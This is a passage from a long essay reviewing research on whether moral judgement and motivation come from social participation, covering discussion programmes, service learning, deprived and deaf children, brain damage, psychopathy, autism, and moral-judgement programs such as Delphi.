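Moshe Blatt, a graduate student of Kohlberg's, tried to move children up the stages by having them argue about dilemmas. He let them disagree, then supported and clarified arguments one stage above those most of the class used. In the larger of two experiments that Blatt and Kohlberg published in 1975, classes of roughly 11- and 15-year-olds met for 18 sessions. Some classes discussed dilemmas with an adult leading, some discussed the same dilemmas without a leader, and the rest had no discussions. The classes led by an adult advanced by about a third of a stage on average, and those that held discussions without a leader gained less.

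The children did better with an adult than when left to cooperate as equals, which is not quite what Piaget would have predicted. But the leader was not the kind of authority Piaget had in mind. According to ASCD's *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education*, teachers using Kohlberg's method helped students reason and ensured the conditions for a useful discussion, but were not supposed to moralise. Blatt also badly wanted the method to work, and an uninterested teacher with the same dilemmas might not have got the same results.

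Ten years later there were enough studies to compare different kinds of course. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985), in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, combined 55 studies that had used the DIT with people ranging from schoolchildren to adults. They reported the results as effect sizes, meaning the average gain divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary.

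*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* gives their main figures. The effect size was about 0.4 for discussing dilemmas with other students and for personal development programmes, which encouraged self-reflection. A gain of 0.41 would raise an average student's score above 66 per cent of the starting scores. For academic courses in subjects such as law and social studies, the effect size was only 0.09, and programmes of three weeks or less did no better. The Center also gives 0.09 as the gain in comparison groups, so students on the academic courses seem to have gained about as much as students who took no course.

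The test favoured the discussion programmes, so this result is weaker evidence for learning by taking part than it seems. Students in those programmes had spent weeks weighing considerations in short stories about moral dilemmas, and the DIT tested the same skill. A student who had spent the term reading about criminal justice might have learned a great deal about who gets punished and why, but the DIT wouldn't have measured it. Schlaefli and colleagues also found larger effects in people over 24, but older participants were more likely to be volunteers, who may have been keener to learn.

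Students also improve without any special programme. The Center cites a review of a dozen studies in which 755 college students gained 0.80 between their first and last years, twice the gain from a typical discussion programme. College students both read a lot and live with new people, so these gains don't show which helps them more.

Later reviews have covered far more people but are harder to interpret. Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023) pooled 214 studies of character education with over 300,000 participants and found an average benefit over control groups, with an effect size of 0.24. Mentoring programmes did better than average, and so did single-session programmes, although there were few of these. If the single-session result holds up, extra hours can't fully explain why some programmes work.

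*The effect of values education on students' attitudes toward values* reports an average effect of 1.55 from 62 Turkish theses, more than six times as large. One middle-school study had an effect size of 7.5, which is hard to believe of any lesson because it would put practically every pupil who took the programme far above practically every pupil who didn't. These theses measured attitudes towards values, and children whose teacher has spent weeks praising honesty know which answers are expected on the questionnaire.

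The best way to teach ethics may depend on what students are supposed to learn. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, reviewed 30 studies of courses for researchers and concluded that each learning outcome should be examined separately. Knowledge improved both with discussion and with individual study. This fits the view that ethics can be learned from records, though knowing the rules about fabricated data is a small part of ethics.

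### Working on someone else's reasons

People who join a discussion hear new arguments, defend their own and have to respond to objections. A reader could also get new arguments from a book. Psychologists began recording what people said to each other to find out which part of discussion helps.

William Damon and Melanie Killen (1982) had children make bracelets in small groups and then decide how to divide ten chocolate bars as a reward. They had to settle whether someone should get more for making more bracelets, and what to give a younger child who wasn't there. Children who took part in these debates were more likely to advance in their reasoning about fairness than children in control groups, including some who had discussed a similar problem with an adult. Mainly children who had started at lower levels benefited. Those who advanced tended to accept each other's suggestions and build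 on them, while those who mostly rejected what others said tended not to change.

Marvin Berkowitz and John Gibbs (1983) studied pairs of undergraduates who disagreed about moral dilemmas. They counted *transactive* remarks, in which one student worked on the other's reasoning, for instance by extending it, pointing out a contradiction or finding a case it didn't fit. If Ann says that promises matter because people rely on them, and Ben asks whether she could break a promise to him that he had forgotten, his question is transactive. If he says only that he has always kept his promises, his remark doesn't count, because it doesn't address her reasoning. Pairs in which at least one student's reasoning advanced had used more transactive discussion than pairs in which neither student's did.

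These recordings show what successful discussions have in common, but not whether transactive remarks caused the improvement. Students who were about to make progress anyway may have been better at spotting contradictions. *A narrative review of undergraduate peer-based healthcare ethics teaching* describes a study of 52 nursing students that has a similar problem. Students who said they discussed ethical issues with each other gained more on the DIT, but they were probably more interested in ethics already. The review also describes a study of 171 dietetics students in three clinical programmes. Moral judgement improved more where the programme encouraged students to discuss dilemmas with each other, and the length of the course didn't explain the gains.

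Piaget's claim that children learn more from equals than from adults has some support. In 1992, Ann Kruger had girls of about eight discuss dilemmas with either another girl or their mothers, and the girls who had talked to each other advanced more. But how parents talk to their children may also matter. Lawrence Walker and John Taylor (1991) recorded 63 families discussing a made-up dilemma and a real one from the child's own life, and tested the children again two years later. Children had advanced most when their parents asked for their opinions, checked that they had understood the answers and offered more advanced reasoning. Lecturing and direct challenges were associated with slower progress. Direct challenges between students would count as transactive, but perhaps children take a parent's objection as an order to agree.

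Walker and Taylor studied existing families, so children whose parents were good at asking questions may have inherited an aptitude for reasoning from them. Together, though, these studies suggest that it helps when someone responds to the particular thing a person has said, and the archivist can't get that kind of response from a file.

None of these four studies included the control group that would matter most for her, people who read a transcript of somebody else's discussion. An experiment Elliot Turiel published in 1966 came closer. Boys imagined asking friends for advice about a dilemma, and the experimenter, playing the friends, gave them prepared arguments on both sides. Boys who heard arguments one stage above their own changed more than those who heard arguments two stages above or one below. The effects were small, and the boys had only one session. But the arguments didn't depend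 on how the boys reacted, so a well-chosen book could have supplied them.

*Online dilemma discussions as a method of enhancing moral reasoning*, which studied graduate students in health and social care, also suggests that encountering better arguments is important. The researchers grouped the students by DIT score to compare different mixtures. They concluded that small groups may not be enough, because students need to encounter more sophisticated thinking than they would produce on their own. Five friends who all think that a promise to a foreigner doesn't count could discuss it transactively without anyone suggesting that it does. The researchers recommended larger debates and direct teaching of philosophical ideas.

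### A partner with no stake in the answer

Recent experiments have begun to separate the effects of discussion from those of human company by adding an artificial partner. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, recruited 217 university students for ten-minute online discussions in groups of three. Each group had to decide whether to program a self-driving car to swerve, stay on course or choose at random when it could save ten pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger. Some groups had three students, while in others the third member was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. They told everyone that the other members were students, and fewer than three in ten students with an artificial partner detected it.

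Students in groups with a supportive program backed up or qualified 86 per cent of their claims, compared with 76 per cent in the all-human groups. The contrarian program made no clear difference to this. About a fifth of all the students changed their minds about the car. Changes were somewhat more common with the contrarian program, but the difference could easily have been chance. Neither program detectably changed how complex the students' explanations were afterwards.

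A program can therefore get people to give more reasons, at least when they think it is a person. But the students may have been copying the program's style, which would explain why their reasoning looked better during the chat but not afterwards. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ten minutes is a very short time, and they don't claim to have shown any lasting moral development. We also can't learn about accountability from this experiment, because the program had nothing to lose if a student treated it unfairly.

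### Twenty hours in the community

Discussing the Heinz dilemma involves little participation in social life, because the case is hypothetical. Some colleges have tried to give students more by having them work with people in the community. In *The effect of community service work on the moral development of college ethics students*, Boss (1994) compared two classes with 71 students in total. Boss randomly chose one class to do 20 hours of community service and keep a journal about it, while the other did an extra essay or test. The same teacher taught both classes, and both discussed moral dilemmas. Students in the service class gained significantly more on the DIT.

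Boss's study is the best-known evidence that community service helps students reason about ethics, and it is better evidence than a comparison between volunteers and everyone else. But Boss randomly assigned two whole classes, not individual students, so an existing difference between the classes, such as livelier students in one, could have affected the result. The service class may also have spent more time thinking about ethics, and the teacher knew which class was supposed to improve. Both classes had read about Kohlberg's stages, so the students knew something about the theory behind the test.

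Other studies have had mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Service-Learning on Moral Development and Moral Orientation* (Bernacki and Jaeger, 2008) reviews Boss's study and three others. One found a similar benefit from roughly 300 hours of service in a course about personal and social responsibility. The other two involved only 15 and 6 hours of service and found no benefit.

Bernacki and Jaeger's students did 30 hours of service, more than Boss's, but their DIT scores didn't change significantly, so longer service doesn't seem to explain the difference. These students had kept homeless men company, tutored children or helped people learn English. They said they had become more compassionate and better able to understand social problems. With only 46 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The students had also chosen their courses, so those who signed up for service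 may already have believed it would improve them.

Bernacki and Jaeger point out that the two successful courses included explicit discussion of moral questions. Perhaps students learn from service mainly when someone helps them think about it. A student who serves soup every week may get faster at it without coming to see that homeless men are more varied than he had supposed.

*Impacts of Community Service on the Moral Development of Associate Degree Students* (Ho, 2010) compared two groups in Hong Kong. Of 31 students on a social ethics course, 17 did a community service project and 14 studied written ethical cases. The DIT showed no difference between the groups, but in interviews students described the service as more rewarding, and Ho concluded that it was effective. That may be right, since the DIT would not detect that a student had become more patient with old people. However, the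 groups were tiny, and Ho taught and coordinated social ethics courses, so students may have guessed what he hoped to hear.

More contact with people in need can even go with lower scores. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* found that medical students relied less on principles and more on existing rules and norms after they moved from the classroom to hospital wards. The researchers thought the hierarchy on the wards might be one reason. That would fit Piaget's view that moral reasoning develops through cooperation between equals, since a student who has to please a consultant is not cooperating with an equal. But the students may also have learned that hospitals need rules, in which case their DIT scores fell because they had learned something true.

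### What students buy

Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence that any ethics class changed what students did outside it. In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer used campus food receipts to look for such evidence. They divided 1,332 students in large philosophy courses at a Californian university by discussion section, with some sections studying the ethics of eating meat and the others charitable giving. Students in the meat sections read an article defending vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film that included scenes from factory farms.

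Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained nearly 14,000 receipts from 495 students. Among those who had studied meat ethics, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the other group it stayed at 52. The change lasted for at least the few weeks in which the researchers tracked purchases.

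This is much better evidence of moral motivation than a questionnaire, because the students were spending their own money on lunch. They were also randomly assigned, and the control group spent as long on a different ethical question, so neither time nor a general interest in ethics explains the result. But the class included a discussion with other students, who may have eaten less meat partly to avoid disapproving looks from each other. In a follow-up, all 730 students read and discussed the article, and half also saw a film, which made no detectable difference to their opinions. The researchers did not test a version without the discussion.

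Andrew Jalil and colleagues came closer to testing information alone. They gave some students at another Californian college a 50-minute talk about how meat affects the climate and people's health. Over the next three years, these students bought about 9 per cent fewer meals with meat than a control group. Some may have done so for their own health. But together the two projects are good evidence that people can change their conduct after studying a moral question, without meeting any of those it harms.

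Like the people who read about the sinking ferry, these students already cared about something relevant, in this case unnecessary suffering. Acting on the article was also simple, because a student who decided against beef could order the beans instead.

### What ethicists do

If one class can change what students eat, we might expect professional ethicists to behave exceptionally well, since they have read more arguments than almost anyone and spend much of their working lives responding to each other's reasoning. In a 2014 study, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this by comparing about 200 ethicists with similar numbers of other philosophers and of professors in other subjects. They asked about things such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against records or the professors' actual behavior.

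Ethicists didn't behave better overall. When the researchers sent emails that appeared to come from students, ethicists answered about 62 per cent of them and the other professors just under 60. Sixty per cent of ethicists thought it was morally bad to regularly eat mammals, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and the difference from the other groups was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that recent, fairly specialised ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from university libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy.

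These comparisons can't show that studying ethics has no effect on ethicists. People may go into the subject because they find it unusually hard to behave well, and they might have behaved worse without it. Most professors also behave decently, so there may be little room for improvement in answering emails. But the results count against the idea that people who are very good at moral reasoning are usually just as motivated to act on it. Ethicists also grew up among other people and took part in thousands of discussions, so taking part in social life doesn't guarantee that motivation either.

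An ethicist who has read many articles about meat may have found a reply to each of them, which a student who has read only one may not have had time to do. Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists may instead aim to be about as good as the people around them, and use their expertise to work out how good that is. In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They again found that ethicists mostly behaved no better than their colleagues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists had stricter views and said they ate less meat.

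## People with missing or unusual social experience

If taking part in social life is necessary for an ethical capacity, people who have done very little of it should lack some part of that capacity. If it is sufficient, everyone who has done plenty of it should have the whole capacity. Some people's histories can be used to test these claims, but their social experience is seldom the only unusual thing about them.

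### Children found alone

In 1800 a boy of about twelve came out of the woods in southern France, where he had apparently lived alone for years. He didn't speak. A young doctor, Jean Itard, named him Victor and spent about five years trying to teach him. Towards the end, Itard tested whether Victor had a sense of justice. When Victor had done his exercises well and could expect praise, Itard dragged him towards the closet he used for punishments. Victor fought back and bit his hand. Itard was delighted, because he thought the bite proved that Victor knew just treatment from unjust.

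The bite may have shown a sense of justice, but a boy with no idea of justice might also bite someone who dragged him towards a closet. Victor had also lived for years by then with Itard and with Madame Guérin, the housekeeper who looked after him, and could have learned about justice from them. If he had gone into the closet without resisting, that wouldn't have shown much either, because he may have been disabled from birth. Philippe Pinel, a leading psychiatrist of the time, thought he had been, which might also explain why his family abandoned him.

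Genie, a Californian girl, spent most of her childhood tied up in a bedroom, until the authorities found her in 1970 at the age of thirteen. Her father beat her for making a noise. She was badly undernourished and had heard so little speech that she understood only a few words. Nobody could tell whether any gaps in her understanding of ethics came from isolation, lack of language, malnutrition or her father's violence.

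Studying more neglected children doesn't by itself show whether being adopted helped them. AJP Audio's *Dr. Lucy King and Dr. Kathryn Humphreys* (2023), a podcast episode about Romanian orphanages, gives the example of a family that adopts a child who is already doing better than the others. If she is still doing better ten years later, the family may not be the reason. To rule this out, someone has to choose at random which children leave the orphanage.

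### The trial in Bucharest

In the early 2000s, researchers in Bucharest studied 136 babies and toddlers whose parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. The children lived in six institutions, where they had food and shelter but shared a small, changing staff with many others. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King and colleagues, 2023) explains that the researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which half of the children would go to foster families. Those children moved at an average age of 22 months, and the others stayed. The city had very little foster care, so the researchers had to find the families themselves. They supported the families regularly and encouraged them to commit to the children.

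Ethicists have debated whether the researchers should have left any children in institutions. The researchers didn't stop the authorities from moving those children out later, and all but 13 of them had gone to families by the age of 18. The trial therefore mostly compares children who joined a well-supported family early with children who joined some family later.

The results most relevant to moral motivation concern *callous-unemotional traits*, which include feeling little guilt and caring little about other people's feelings. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, measured these traits at age twelve in 95 of the children who had started life in institutions. On average, these children had higher levels of the traits than 50 local children who had never lived in an institution. Among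 the boys, those the researchers had assigned to foster care had significantly lower levels than those who had stayed in institutions.

The effect is less clear than that paper's title suggests. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two groups' average scores didn't differ significantly when boys and girls were combined. Children who had stayed were 7.2 times more likely to score above a very high cut-off, but so few children score that high that this figure probably depends on a handful of them. The scores also came from caregivers, and foster parents may describe the children in their care more generously than staff would. In a separate study of Romanian children adopted by British families, those who had spent longer in institutions were not noticeably more callous.

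The researchers found other benefits in the children's social behaviour. For *Effects of Early Intervention and the Moderating Effects of Brain Activity* (2012), Almas, Degnan and colleagues asked teachers to rate the children's social skills at age eight. Children who had moved to foster families before they were 20 months old did as well as children who had never lived in an institution. Those who had moved later or stayed in institutions did worse. For *The Effects of Early Institutionalization and Foster Care Intervention* (2014), the researchers watched each child do several tasks with an unfamiliar child. The foster children were less reticent than the others when giving a short speech.

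Some of the difference lasted into adulthood. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a follow-up of 93 of the children at about age 18, which tested practical skills such as communicating and getting on with people. The foster group performed at a level typical of age 15.2, and the other group at a level typical of age 12.5. Both groups were well behind young adults who had never lived in an institution.

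These are good reasons to put children in families, but they don't show which part of family life matters. King and colleagues found that foster care raised IQ by about 0.4 standard deviations and that foster children grew bigger. Foster care had its largest effect, about 0.6 standard deviations, on a disorder in which children don't seek comfort from anyone when upset. So the foster children gained attachments and intellectual ability as well as company. They may also have eaten better, although children who get little affection can grow slowly even with enough food.

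Humphreys and colleagues found that boys were less callous at twelve if their caregivers had responded to their distress when they were small. This responsiveness statistically explained much of the benefit of foster care, while the caregivers' warmth did not. A nurse can be affectionate to every child on her ward and still not notice that one of them has been crying for an hour. That child is among people, but his actions don't affect what they do. The finding therefore fits the view that children need people to respond to them. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign which foster parents would be responsive, and some boys may have received more responsive care because they were easier to comfort.

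The trial also doesn't test what happens to children with no social life at all. Those who stayed in the institutions lived with dozens of other children, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn fairness if Piaget was right that children learn it from their equals. Pasalich and colleagues note that many children with such histories show normal empathy for their age. The trial is therefore some evidence that early deprivation makes people less likely to care about others, but not that it makes caring impossible. The tests of callousness and social skill also don't show how well these children could judge whether an act was wrong.

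### Watching without conversation

Unlike the archivist, who has language but no company, some deaf people grew up around others but had little language in common with them. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom don't know a sign language when the child is born. Until the child learns one, or learns to understand speech, she can see her family talking every day without knowing what they are talking about.

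Psychologists have studied how missing or unusual social experience affects children's understanding of other people's beliefs. In the usual test, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and a second doll moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where the first doll will look for it. *False belief understanding in deaf children* reports that children generally pass tests like this at about four, though some researchers think that even babies expect people to act on false beliefs. Deaf children of hearing parents often pass several years late. Deaf children whose deaf parents have signed to them from birth generally pass at about the usual age, so deafness itself isn't the cause of the delay.

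*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which deaf children who learned language late were still behind on tests that used almost no words. This suggests that their difficulty was not just in understanding the question about the doll. Those who knew more words did better, and so did those who understood sentences like "she thought the marble was in the basket".

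Deaf children in Nicaragua began to invent a sign language when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first of them had few signs for what people think or believe. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested some of them as adults and reported in 2009 that they were worse than younger signers at recognizing when someone held a false belief. The younger signers had learned a richer version of the language. Two years after the first test, the older signers had learned more signs for thoughts and beliefs, and they did better.

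Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned an established language and communicated with their families in gestures of their own. They did as well as the comparison groups at working out what someone sitting elsewhere could see, but worse on questions about false beliefs, despite a lifetime of watching people look for lost things in the wrong place. The sample was small, and some hearing adults with little schooling also failed the false-belief questions. Still, the results are evidence against relying on observation alone. These adults had also taken part in family life, which suggests that social participation may not be enough without a language for talking about what people think.

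Someone who has trouble understanding what others believe could misjudge their actions morally, because people often excuse harm done unknowingly. In 2011, Melanie Killen and colleagues told hearing children about a pupil who threw away a paper bag while tidying up, not knowing that another child's cupcake was inside. Children who failed to understand what the pupil believed were more likely to think that she had meant harm. Deaf children who are late to understand false beliefs might make the same mistake. In 1983, Carol Kusché and Mark Greenberg found that deaf children also came to understand "good" and "bad" later than hearing children did.

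Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals*, suggest that earlier diagnosis and better hearing devices may since have reduced the differences between deaf and hearing people. Some of the remaining differences could come from the tests. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* criticises a study of deaf young adults that probably tested them in written language, which may have been harder for them than for hearing people. A child who can't yet say where a doll will look in a false-belief test may still be kind to her sister and see that it was wrong to hit her, but she may not see that her sister has an excuse.

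This is fairly encouraging for the archivist, because the most useful thing these children lacked was conversation about what people think and want, and her files are full of it. But she must have learned to read, and nobody knows how a person could do that without first talking to someone.

### Two good homes

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had had ample opportunity to learn ethics from other people. Both came from stable homes, with educated parents who gave them a lot of time and whose other children had no similar behavioural problems. One, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a 23-year-old man, had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had lasting damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead.

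The woman seemed to recover within days. When she was three, her parents noticed that she hardly responded to scolding or punishment. As a teenager she lied, stole from her family and was often violent. The man was a quieter child, but he later ran up large debts, stole things and sometimes attacked people. Neither expressed guilt. Their general intelligence was normal, and both read at least as well as most people.

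They thought about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as Kohlberg found children of about ten often do. They also struggled to think of ways to settle everyday conflicts. Anderson and colleagues gave them a card game in which some packs pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Most people gradually learn to avoid those packs, and begin to sweat slightly just before choosing one. These two did neither, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat as it does anyone else.

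Parents, teachers and friends had been responding to both of them for twenty years, so being among people who respond isn't enough for moral judgement or motivation. A learner also has to be able to use the responses. The woman had seen many disapproving faces, but if disapproval didn't trouble her, she may have learned little from them. Good books hadn't made up for this either. As far as the report shows, though, nobody had tried to teach either of them ethics in a way that depended less on reward and punishment, which Anderson and colleagues thought might be worth trying.

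By contrast, people who suffer similar damage as adults can still reason well about social and moral problems. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who also worked on the 1999 study, described a patient he called Elliot, who had been a good husband and a successful businessman until he developed a brain tumour in his thirties. After the operation he made disastrous decisions, lost his savings and divorced twice. Yet in the laboratory he could suggest sensible solutions to social problems and reason about Kohlberg's dilemmas as well as most adults. He once listed many things a person might do, then said he still wouldn't know which to choose.

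Anderson and colleagues had studied more than 25 patients whose damage occurred in adulthood. These patients generally kept their knowledge of social rules, and though they often behaved badly, they seldom stole or hurt people. The researchers suggested that people need certain emotional responses to acquire moral knowledge, but can keep much of it after losing those responses. This would also explain why someone like Elliot, who learned what to do while he still cared about it, can have moral judgement without the motivation that normally goes with it.

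There were only two patients, and their injuries weren't identical to those of the adults. The same laboratory later studied more people with early damage and found similar difficulties, though their severity varied. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes one of these people, who thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. The moral judgement of people injured as adults isn't entirely normal either. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they answer most moral questions as others do, but are more willing to kill one person with their own hands to save several. They also tend to judge acts by their results and overlook what the person intended.

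### Whether psychopaths know what is wrong

Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a combination of traits that includes lack of guilt, lack of concern for others, deceitfulness and recklessness. The psychopath, as philosophers usually imagine him, would be a second example of someone who has gained moral judgement from social life but not the motivation to act on it. Researchers have studied whether real people with these traits have that judgement.

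Many studies of psychopathy have used a task first developed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it (a conventional rule), but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says (a moral rule). In 1995, James Blair gave such questions to ten psychopathic men and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopathic men mostly failed to make the distinction. Blair thought this was because they felt little empathy, so they didn't see the victim's pain as a reason that an act is wrong even when a teacher allows it.

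But these men treated conventional rules as if they were moral ones, saying that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. One might expect someone who didn't take morality seriously to treat moral rules as conventional instead. Blair suggested that the men wanted to show how much they had reformed. If he was right, the test measured what they thought would impress a psychologist, and they may have known the difference between moral and conventional rules.

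In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 offenders that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked which ones, so they couldn't condemn everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, though some psychopathic traits did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

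This study is better because it is much larger and deals with the most obvious problem in Blair's. But its question was also different, because Blair's men had to say what they themselves thought was wrong, while these offenders could succeed by saying what most people think is wrong. Hart's observer could do that, and so could an archivist with a file of verdicts. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that separated these two judgments by asking some people whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others in both their own standards and their idea of society's.

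Other experiments have found small differences in judgement. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others about cases in which somebody caused harm, meant to cause harm, or both. The two groups mostly agreed, but the psychopathic prisoners were more lenient about accidents. The researchers thought other people are stricter because they feel for the person who got hurt. The lenient answer isn't obviously worse, since there is a good case for not blaming people for accidents.

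Differences in motivation are easier to find. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read dilemmas and said whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The students were only imagining what they would do, and few of them can have had traits as severe as those doctors see in secure hospitals.

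Some of these people did not have a normal upbringing. Pasalich and colleagues distinguish children whose callousness seems to be mainly genetic from children who have learned to switch off their feelings after abuse or neglect. In the second group, social life may have caused the callousness. The villager's brother reproached him for a week and then forgave him. A child whose father hits him whenever he cries is also taking part in social life, but he may learn that it is safer not to feel anything.

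### Conscience and autism

Philosophers who think empathy is the basis of morality have often cited psychopaths as evidence. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett objected that researchers also attributed a lack of empathy to autistic people, many of whom are very conscientious. She attributed psychopaths' moral failings to a lack of concern for acting on good reasons, rather than a lack of empathy. An autistic person who finds it hard to sense what others feel can still want to treat them properly, and can work out how by considering the reasons and applying rules consistently. Kennett thought this supported Kant, who based morality on reason, against Hume, who based it on feeling.

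Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks in the early 1990s that she kept something like a library of videotapes in her mind, showing how people had behaved in various circumstances. She played them over and over until she could predict what someone would do in a similar situation. She also read a great deal, including the *Wall Street Journal*, and described the whole process as strictly logical.

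One objection to Kennett is that this kind of conscience may rest on feeling too. Victoria McGeer suggested that some autistic people care about rules because they have a passion for order. Another objection is that "empathy" covers two abilities. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith distinguished between working out what someone feels and being affected by it. A man may fail to notice that his wife is upset but be very distressed when she tells him. If autistic people have difficulty only with noticing, Hume could still be right that they behave well because they care about others. Psychopaths would be the reverse, noticing what people feel but not being affected by it.

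Experiments on moral judgement partly support the distinction. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children separated moral rules from conventional ones, even those children who failed tests about false beliefs. In 2011, Joseph Moran and colleagues compared 13 autistic adults with 13 others. The autistic adults could all say what a character in a story believed, but they blamed people more for accidental harm than the others did. Young and colleagues' prisoners had blamed people less for it. We would not expect the autistic adults' response from people who were indifferent to victims.

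More recent work questions whether autistic people have a general deficit in empathy. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that people who had trouble identifying their own feelings had weaker brain responses to someone else's pain. This trouble is common among autistic people, but many don't have it, and once the researchers accounted for it, being autistic made no difference to the response. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If an autistic woman and her non-autistic neighbour misread each other, it is arbitrary to say that only she lacks empathy. For the same reason, Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) asks about non-autistic people what philosophers had asked about autistic people, and objects to arguments that would exclude autistic people from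 the moral community.

Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested part of Milton's idea in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. When they repeated the test with 311 people, in a study published in 2025, mixed chains did as well as the others. The second result weakens the claim that the two groups have special trouble with each other. Both studies count against the claim that autistic people are poor at communicating in general, though neither tested empathy directly.

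If the premise of a deficit is wrong, Kennett's argument against Hume loses most of its force, because conscientious autistic people may care about others. Her description of how some of them reach moral verdicts could still be correct, and it would show that a person can reach by explicit reasoning the verdicts others reach by intuition, without being any less motivated. Philosophers who understand responsibility as a kind of conversation have a related problem, which *Conversation, Responsibility, and Autism Spectrum Disorder* raises against Michael McKenna. If being responsible means being good at following what others express when they blame us, the theory may wrongly exclude people who find this hard but are plainly accountable. We can reason and quarrel with them, which Strawson thought we couldn't do with anyone we merely manage.

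Autistic people grow up in families and go to school like everyone else, and many put more effort into social life than their neighbours do, so they aren't examples of missing participation. Their experience suggests that a person could learn a lot the archivist's way, by comparing cases and looking for the reasons behind them. But Grandin had been present for much of what was in her library, and she could go back the next day and check whether she had understood someone correctly.

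## Machines trained on recorded moral judgements

Temple Grandin could check the scenes she remembered against the people in them. Engineers can now train a computer program on far more records than she could have watched or read, but the program will have met none of the people in them. Such a program is the closest thing to the archivist that anyone has built. If it judges new cases well, a learner can learn to judge at least that well without taking part in social life.

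Early attempts were small and, like Guarini's networks, relied on a person to pick out what mattered in each case. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a program that learned from one medical ethicist. She considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment, and scored each possible response for how well it served four duties: respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also said which response was right. The program searched for a way of combining the scores that reproduced all her verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer to each case.

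### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online. Anyone could type in an act and get a moral verdict on it. The researchers first described the program in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and where it fails.

Jiang and colleagues started with a language model that Google had trained on a vast amount of ordinary text. Other researchers had then trained it on questions about how the everyday world works, because judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing about electricity. Jiang and colleagues then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Each item paired a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", with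 a verdict, such as "it's bad".

The researchers assembled the 1.7 million judgements by combining four existing collections and using software to multiply the examples. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to agree with the first and disagree with the second. Most of the people who had supplied the judgements were educated white Americans doing small paid tasks online. Their verdicts seldom included a full explanation, but a learner can infer more about their reasons from "rude" or "dangerous" than from "wrong".

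Delphi matched people's judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on situations excluded from its training. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, matched them 79.5 per cent of the time without being given any examples. Some of that gap is probably due to the lack of examples, since GPT-3, an older model, went from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when the researchers gave it 30 examples of the kind of answer they wanted.

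Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on only a thousandth of the Norm Bank, fewer than 2,000 examples. Training on the full set added about six percentage points. This suggests that most of the knowledge Delphi needed came from its earlier training on text, and that the Norm Bank's judgements mainly trained it to apply that knowledge.

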